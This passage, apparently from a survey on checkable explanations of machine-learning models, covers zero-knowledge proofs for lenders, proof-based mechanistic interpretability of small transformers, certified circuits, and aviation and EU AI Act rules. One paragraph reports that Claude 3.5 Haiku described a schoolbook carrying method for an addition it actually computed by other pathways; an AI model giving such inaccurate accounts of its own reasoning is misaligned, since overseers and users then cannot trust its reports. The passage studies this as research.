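Her inspection also has limits. She sees the model at one point in time, and the lender may replace it the next day. She probably can't examine every refusal, and customers have to trust her competence and independence. With ExpProof, each customer can check a proof about their own case.

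The two approaches work better together. While the auditor has the model, she can recalculate the lender's commitment from the files and publicly confirm that it matches. If the lender later switches to another model, it can't produce valid proofs for the new model under the old commitment. A refused customer would then rely on the auditor's judgment of the model and on the proof that the audited model refuses her.

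*TeleSparse (2025)* suggests that auditors could use zero-knowledge proofs to check a model for discrimination without seeing its weights. This would protect the lender's secret better, but the auditor could no longer notice the trick with the whole numbers.

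## Certificates for claims about the inside of a transformer

Every certificate described so far concerns which outputs a model gives for which inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how the model computes those outputs by trying to work out what each part of a trained network calculates. Many study transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or numbers, and represents each as a list of numbers. Its attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, and its MLP layers, made of neurons like those described earlier, process the information at each position.

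A typical mechanistic explanation is "this head finds the largest number and copies it". One way to make it precise is to write g for what the head computes and h for the stated function, and to claim that

for every x in X: | g(x) − h(x) | ≤ ε

The informal sentence leaves out the set of inputs X and the permitted error ε. Even if it specified both, the claim could be true but unimportant, because the head's output might not affect the rest of the network. Researchers have therefore looked for statements that connect a component's behavior to that of the whole network.

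### Better explanations, shorter proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose to certify a lower bound on a network's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92% across all 16.8 million possible input sequences.

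The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller, then copies what it attends to. For the sequence 5, 40, 12, 39, it gives roughly 77% of its attention to 40 and almost all the rest to 39, so the model outputs 40.

To turn this explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a number C(M) from the weights of a model M. They proved that, for any model of this design, C(M) is never higher than M's true accuracy. The proof for a particular model consists of that theorem and a record of running the program on its weights. The bound holds even if the explanation is mistaken, though it may then be too low to be useful.

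The simplest such program runs the model on every sequence, which requires no understanding. A shorter proof uses the way attention works. Since the head takes a weighted average, a mixture of 5s and 12s can't mislead it more than all 5s or all 12s would. The program therefore only needs to consider sequences with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, 100 of them variants of this last kind. These are typical results, averaged over the 151 models:

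| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick shows how much a bound can depend on the proof used to derive it. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on y. The first is 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2, while the second is about 10 when y = 1 and about 0 when y = 2. Minimising each term separately gives a lower bound of about 0, although the sum is always about 10. Moving the second term's average for each y into the first term before minimising raises the bound to about 10.

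Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely. Even in the clearest case, though, the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation. Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs both require and provide understanding, but they acknowledge that their own proofs produced no qualitatively new insight into the models.

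The main obstacle was what the researchers call compounding structureless noise. No explanation matches a network exactly, so a proof has to allow for the worst effect the unexplained part could have. If a hundred errors of 0.1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but a proof that can't rule out all the signs being the same has to allow for 10. In these models, the product of four matrices determines the head's attention. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up.

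### Using proofs to test explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the method to settle a disagreement. Two teams had published different explanations of how small trained networks, given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, work out the result of doing one after the other.

Wu and colleagues proposed a third and gave it to a checking program V along with the network's weights θ. They required that

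V(θ, π) ≤ accuracy(θ)

whatever the explanation π says. So π plays the part of the certificate w in the definition of a certifying algorithm, and nobody has to trust its author. The program builds an idealised network that follows π exactly. If the right answer beats every wrong one by at least 5 points there, and the real network's margin is at most 3 points smaller, the real network is also right.

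The researchers trained 100 networks. One of the earlier explanations gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network. The new one guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. For roughly half the networks, the new explanation also gave a bound of 0%. The researchers inspected these networks and found that many lacked some of the structure the explanation described, so the failed proofs had exposed a gap in their understanding.

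A bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, since a better proof might give a tighter bound. The usual alternative is to alter something inside the network and see whether its behaviour changes as expected, but this can support a false explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated earlier tests of this kind on a network for which the explanation could not be true, the results still supported it.

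Neither of these studies dealt with an MLP layer inside a transformer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, examined one in a network that adds two numbers and subtracts 59 if the total reaches 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier work had described what goes into the layer and what comes out. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve:

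∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ runs from −π to π, a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. This let them bound the layer's error without trying every pair of inputs. They count a bound as informative if it shows that the error is smaller than the quantity being approximated, which is a weak standard.

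In all this work, people had to find the explanation by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) starts instead from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network trained to describe another network's internal state as a combination of features. A single procedure can turn any crosscoder into a proof. Part of the error comes from treating features separately when a neuron responds to several of them. If two features contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron, its output is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but treating them separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3.

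### What a BlockCert certificate covers

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, applied certificates to real language models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Such models consist of a stack of blocks, each usually containing attention heads and an MLP layer. BlockCert writes out a replacement for a block in a simple, explicit format and issues a certificate that contains:

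- the model, the block, the prompts used and the pass marks
- the largest and average differences between the outputs of the two blocks
- the share of tokens on which they agree closely, and similar measures of coverage
- hashes of the files

A checker confirms the result of an experiment by recomputing the measurements from the files. It has no record of reasoning to follow.

The measured differences are small. For GPT-2 small, the average difference was about 0.0000002 on two prompts. Andric lists worst-case differences for five TinyLlama blocks, which ranged from 0.002 to 0.041 on ten prompts totaling 251 tokens. A TinyLlama built entirely from replacement blocks predicted the text of those ten prompts as well as the original model did.

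Andric also proved a theorem in Lean about whole models. Suppose that each replacement block differs from the original by at most εᵢ on every input, and that neither version increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor Lᵢ. Then the outputs of the two models differ by at most

Σ εᵢ · (the product of Lⱼ over all later blocks j)

With three blocks, errors of 0.01 and factors of 2, the limit is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07.

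The theorem assumes a limit on the error for every input, but the certificates give only the largest error on the recorded prompts. The factors by which the theorem allows each block to amplify an error are also very large. Andric's estimates for the five blocks run from about 160,000 to 600,000, and they rely partly on bounds that hold only in a limited region. If all 21 blocks after TinyLlama's first had a factor of 160,000, the theorem would allow the first block's error to grow by a factor with 110 digits, whereas the largest difference he observed anywhere in the model was about 2.

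He states that the certificates guarantee nothing about unseen inputs. This is a serious limitation for an explanation. For example, the claim "The network copies the last number" is false of the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, but it would pass a check on any set of recorded sequences in which the largest number came last.

BlockCert's replacement blocks use the original weights, so they don't explain the model. The small errors come from doing the same arithmetic in different software. Andric acknowledges that somebody still has to work out what the weights mean. The certificates may be more useful as records of changes to a model. When Andric reduced the output of one TinyLlama MLP layer to about a third, the model refused 3 of 12 harmful requests instead of none, according to a keyword test. The certificate records exactly which change he made and which requests he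 tried.

### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that supposedly produces some behaviour. Researchers test a circuit, usually on a sample of inputs, by fixing everything outside it at constant values and checking whether the output stays roughly the same.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, check a circuit over a whole region of inputs rather than a sample. They place the circuit beside the full network so that both receive the same input, then use a verifier to check whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. For small networks that classify handwritten digits, only 19% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, compared with all of those found with the verifier. The circuits found with the verifier had about 16 neurons instead of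 13, and each took ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

Removing unnecessary parts from a circuit is harder than removing unnecessary features from an abductive explanation. Suppose a network has three parts that output x2, x1 and x1, and combines their outputs with "exclusive or", which returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the network returns x2. Removing either copy changes the result, but removing both doesn't. A test that removes one part at a time would therefore wrongly keep all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that, subject to a technical condition, this can't happen if the circuit must also work for every value that the parts outside it could take.

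A second party would have to trust their verifier, α,β-CROWN, or run another. The networks are also small image classifiers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a method for pretrained transformers that guarantees a mechanism observed on one input holds for all inputs within a bounded distance of it. Neither guarantee covers inputs further away.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different weakness, which is that changing a few of the example inputs can change the circuit that researchers find. Their method deletes examples at random, searches for the circuit again, and repeats this 1,000 times. A part counts as certified if it appears in more than a share τ of the results. If p is the chance of deleting each example, the certified parts stay the same after any r additions, removals or substitutions, where r is

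log(1.5 − τ) / log p

rounded down. With their usual settings for images, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. It holds with 99.9% confidence, because the shares are estimates. On one language task, the certified circuit in GPT-2 small matched the accuracy of the ordinary one with 13% of the network's connections instead of 30%.

However, a stable result is not necessarily a correct one. A search program that always returned the same ten parts, whatever the examples, would be perfectly stable. In the image tests, the certified circuits scored 94% on one set of difficult photographs, while the full network scored only 7%. Anani and colleagues infer that certification removes misleading features, but they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. It is also doubtful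 that a circuit so much more accurate than the network explains how the network behaves.

### Is proof at this scale worth attempting?

The case against such certificates is strong for large language models. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because longer ones made the exhaustive proof infeasible, and their shorter proofs gave much weaker accuracy bounds even for a one-layer network. BlockCert's worst-case bounds for real models were too loose to be useful. A proof also needs a specification, and nobody has written one for "gives a helpful answer".

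Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates that hold in typical cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) takes a related approach, calculating a network's average output from its weights. It deals with networks with random weights and describes trained networks as a key open challenge.

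Whether a weaker guarantee is enough depends on its purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether her explanation has gaps can learn a lot from a bound on a small network, as Wu and colleagues did. An estimate that a model misbehaves on one input in a million may be enough for someone whose inputs arrive by chance, but it offers little protection against an attacker who searches for those inputs.

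### Explanations that a language model writes

People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. Suppose a lender's model assesses an application and writes "I refused because your savings were too low". This could mean that higher savings would have changed the decision, or that low savings guaranteed a refusal whatever the other facts were. Because the sentence is ambiguous, a checker has no formal statement to test. A person can choose the first meaning, raise the savings in the application and run the model again. If the model then approves the loan, the changed application is a witness for the claim as she interpreted it, but she still won't know whether the sentence describes the calculation that led to the refusal.

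There is evidence that a model's description of its own computation can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This is a single example, and the tracing used a simplified stand-in for the network, so the researchers' account has no certificate either. But it contains specific claims about parts of the network, which others can test by altering those parts.

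## What aviation authorities and AI laws ask of machine learning and its explanations

A company with a proof certificate about its model may still need an authority's approval, and the authority decides what evidence counts. Aviation authorities have judged software for decades, and their main standard, DO-178C, grades it by the harm a failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and lower levels are for software whose failure would be less serious. The standard assumes that people wrote the software to meet stated requirements, which is only partly true of a trained model.

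### Code coverage and missing requirements

If a programmer writes the lender's rule x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) as ordinary code, the requirement "no loan without proof of income" gets its own line, which an auditor can find. Testers also measure code coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. The line that refuses applicants without proof of income runs only when a test includes such an applicant, so testers must include one to reach full coverage.

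A trained model could follow the same rule by granting the loan whenever

2x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 3

The model's code performs the same operations for every applicant, so a single test with the applicant (1,1,1) runs every line. Suppose training had produced a first weight of 3 instead of 2. The applicant (1,1,1) would still get the loan and coverage would still be 100%, but the model would also approve (1,0,0), whom the lender should refuse. The mistake is in a weight, which an auditor can't trace to any one requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, make the same objection to coverage in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, noting that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree.

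Engineers often turn to machine learning because, unlike the lender, they can't write their rule down. Nobody can list the pixel patterns that make up a runway, so engineers collect labelled pictures, which then serve as part of the requirement. If no picture shows a runway under snow, the requirement has a gap, and a reviewer who reads only the written part won't see it.

### EASA's guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning but has not finished its rules. An international committee is writing a technical standard alongside them. This was the position in early October 2026:

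| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance published in March 2024 for AI that assists or cooperates with people |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Proposed rules published on 10 November 2025 |
| ARP6983/ED-324, the committee's standard | Draft, due for publication on 31 December 2026 |

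Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human involvement, and to other techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice of proposed rules would follow in 2026. In September, EASA (2026) gave a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities a list of recent work that doesn't include a second notice.

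The guidance centres on "learning assurance", which means planned steps that give confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an applicant must document where the data came from, test the model on independent data, and show that moving the model from the training computers to the aircraft did not degrade its behaviour. EASA will initially accept only models that finish learning before they enter service, and it will accept none at levels A or B.

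EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results. Developers and certifiers need enough technical detail to justify the model's behaviour, while pilots and controllers need explanations they can use at work. The guidance allows methods such as heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that are thought to have influenced the result. If the developers can't gain full insight into the model, EASA expects other safety measures to compensate.

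The word "reliable" nearly requires explanations to be correct. But a checker can't test whether a heatmap is correct until somebody states what its colours mean, and the definition doesn't specify how reliable an explanation has to be or who should confirm it.

EASA is open to formal methods but hasn't committed to them. In its guidance, it asks for quantifiable limits on how far a model's performance may fall on new inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can establish correctness over the whole input space, which may be large. This is a good argument for using proofs where they are feasible, but it doesn't show that EASA requires them. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis, and list formal analysis of networks among several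 methods still being explored as ways to comply.

EASA's position on tools is more promising for proof certificates. In its September paper, EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, while a tool whose unverified output matters for safety should be qualified according to the risk. DO-178C treats conventional tools similarly. An engineer who uses the verifier Marabou could therefore argue that Marabou doesn't need qualification because a proof checker verifies its results. The authority would then be relying on the checker, so it could ask for evidence about that much smaller program instead.

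### The joint standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, formed their joint committee in 2019. It first published a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to establish why engineers can't rely on existing standards for AI. The new standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is meant to fill that gap. It could let an aircraft maker prepare one set of evidence for both American and European authorities, as DO-178C does.

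In August 2025 the committee described the seventh draft of the standard in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first edition will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. A ballot on an earlier version drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026, with worked examples and other supporting documents to follow in mid-2027.

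The first edition excludes human factors, so it is unlikely to settle what a pilot should be told about a model's output. The committee's presentation focuses on requirements, data quality and measured performance, and its text doesn't cover formal methods or tool qualification. It describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On that view, a proof that a model never does something would add useful evidence, but the usual goal would still be an acceptable error rate.

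The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the model they deliver. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model, including its expected error, the completeness of its data, and its sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly). Verifiers can already prove limits on sensitivity for some networks. Expected error depends on how often each kind of input occurs in flight, so checking it also requires statistics.

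### What the FAA has accepted so far

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Collins Aerospace brought it a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes and replaces a slower conventional algorithm. A bad recommendation would do little harm because the pilot decides, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, and supplied test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

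Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, don't mention a formal proof as part of that evidence. They expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but neither their paper nor EASA's conference paper reports an approval based on a formal proof about a network. The Collins network was also unusually easy to specify, because engineers could compare its answers with those of the algorithm it replaced, a reference that a network for recognising runways doesn't have.

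*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report sponsored by the FAA, covers a harder case. It develops safety arguments for a hypothetical level A system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The arguments have to establish three properties. "Intent" means that the stated behaviour is what people need, "correctness" means that the system behaves as stated, and "innocuity" means that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. A proof certificate would mainly support correctness. Paul and colleagues insist that analysing the network alone is not enough, much as a proof about a car's braking network doesn't show that the car will stop in time. Their report is research, not FAA policy.

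### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. If a lender buys such a system, the company that developed it is the "provider" and the lender is the "deployer".

Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must contain information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear". The word "correct" applies to the instructions, and a manual could be correct even if the explanation tool it describes sometimes gives false explanations. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy from the system but sets no test for the explanations that accompany its results.

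Under Article 86, an applicant whom the lender refuses on the basis of the system's output can ask the lender for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The refusal must affect her significantly, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't mention a proof or a check by anyone else. A court might well decide that a false explanation isn't meaningful, and the Court of Justice's data protection ruling in the Austrian credit case supports that reading. But she would first need a reason to suspect that the explanation was false.

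Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the provider does this itself by reviewing its quality management and technical documentation. An outside body has to assess some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, if the provider hasn't fully applied the official standards. Public authorities can later demand a provider's documentation, and its source code if the documents and tests are not enough. An authority with that access could have a certificate checked, but the Act doesn't oblige the provider to produce one.

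Few of these duties apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it may be of little use to a refused customer before December 2027.

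The Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly: EU lawmakers must take them into account in aviation rules. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as the response to this obligation. The high-risk requirements include transparency to deployers but not the individual right to an explanation.

### What certification experts expect from explanations

Some experts doubt that explanations can contribute much to an approval. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews held between January and March 2024 with 15 people who knew about both explainable AI and certification. All came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers found them through their own professional networks.

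The interviewees had used explanations successfully to find errors and biases in models, to check during development whether a model's behaviour was plausible, and to understand their data. Many used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, although they knew it had been criticised and doubted its reliability. The interviewees were less impressed by explanations as a way to win users' trust, because a user who doesn't understand the model usually doesn't understand the explanation method either.

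They disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. One group expected explanations to have little influence, because authorities can set performance thresholds and because explanations of complex systems are neither robust nor complete enough. The other thought that anything that exposes defects early should be part of the process, alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies. That makes it hard to enforce a legal demand for "sufficient" transparency.

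Two interviewees raised the more basic problem that certifiers have no process for checking whether a manufacturer's evidence is correct. Certifiers assume that it is and examine whether it meets the requirements of a standard. This may be tolerable for a record of which tests the engineers ran, since a false record usually means that somebody lied or was careless. But an explanation program can produce false evidence even when everybody is honest. A manufacturer could submit one of SHAP's misleading zero scores in good faith, and the certifier could accept it as evidence that the model ignores the feature.

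According to Fresz and colleagues, the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data or on accidental features of the images, and manufacturers can make this analysis a pass-or-fail test. If the explanation method used in the analysis is wrong, a model could pass even though it recognises lorries by the motorway behind them.

The researchers ask whether manufacturers should guarantee such evidence or certifiers should learn to examine how it was produced. A proof certificate is another option, but it would not resolve the interviewees' other doubts, such as whether busy doctors have time to read explanations.

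Fresz and colleagues expect that more interviews with similar experts would add nothing, since opinions had converged on two views. That is plausible for people in the same professional circles, but less so for aviation regulators elsewhere or researchers who work on explanations with proofs. The interviewees expected formal verification of specific properties to matter more than explanations for certification.

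### Should regulators require proofs?

If a lender uses a small decision tree, one program can prove that an explanation is correct and another can check the proof with little computation. A regulator could reasonably refuse to accept the lender's word instead. The same applies to an engineer who claims that a small collision-avoidance network never gives a particular answer. Requiring a checkable proof would also address the certifiers' worry about incorrect evidence, at least for precisely stated claims. It would fit the interviewees' request for clear requirements too, since "supply a certificate that this checker accepts" is easier to follow than "be sufficiently transparent".

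The objection is that regulators would reward whatever is easy to prove. An aircraft maker might choose a small network that misses more obstacles over a large one that misses fewer, because only the small one comes with a proof. It might also prove that tiny changes to an image don't affect the result but neglect the effect of fog, which is harder to define. A Collins engineer quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argues for judging each function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network.

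*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues for certifying AI statistically because of the limits of formal verification. It notes that verifying a network is NP-complete, and says the methods are intractable beyond a few thousand neurons and need full access to the model. The size limit is too strict as a general rule. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the PANDA system described earlier proved a narrow property of a network with 2.9 million parameters. Access is also less of an obstacle if the owner supplies a zero-knowledge proof, as in ExpProof.

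Statistical evidence can be gathered for models of any size. If a model passes three million independent tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one input in a million, provided the tests resemble real use. This may be the right kind of evidence for an obstacle detector. It is less useful to a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know whether the explanation she received is true rather than how often the lender's explanations are wrong.

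If lenders had to supply proofs only where they exist, a lender could avoid the duty by switching to a model that nobody can verify. Requiring proofs for every model would rule out large networks, even where they are safer. Regulators could avoid part of this choice by first asking for witnesses, which are examples that show a claim is true. If a lender tells a customer that a guarantor would have changed the decision, it can supply the altered application, which an authority can check with little computation even for a large network. Other claims, such as "your income alone was enough", need a proof that no counterexample exists. For these, a regulator could require the lender to state whether it has proved the claim, tested it on a sample or done neither. A lender with a large model could still comply, but it could no longer present an explanation tested only on a sample as a guarantee.
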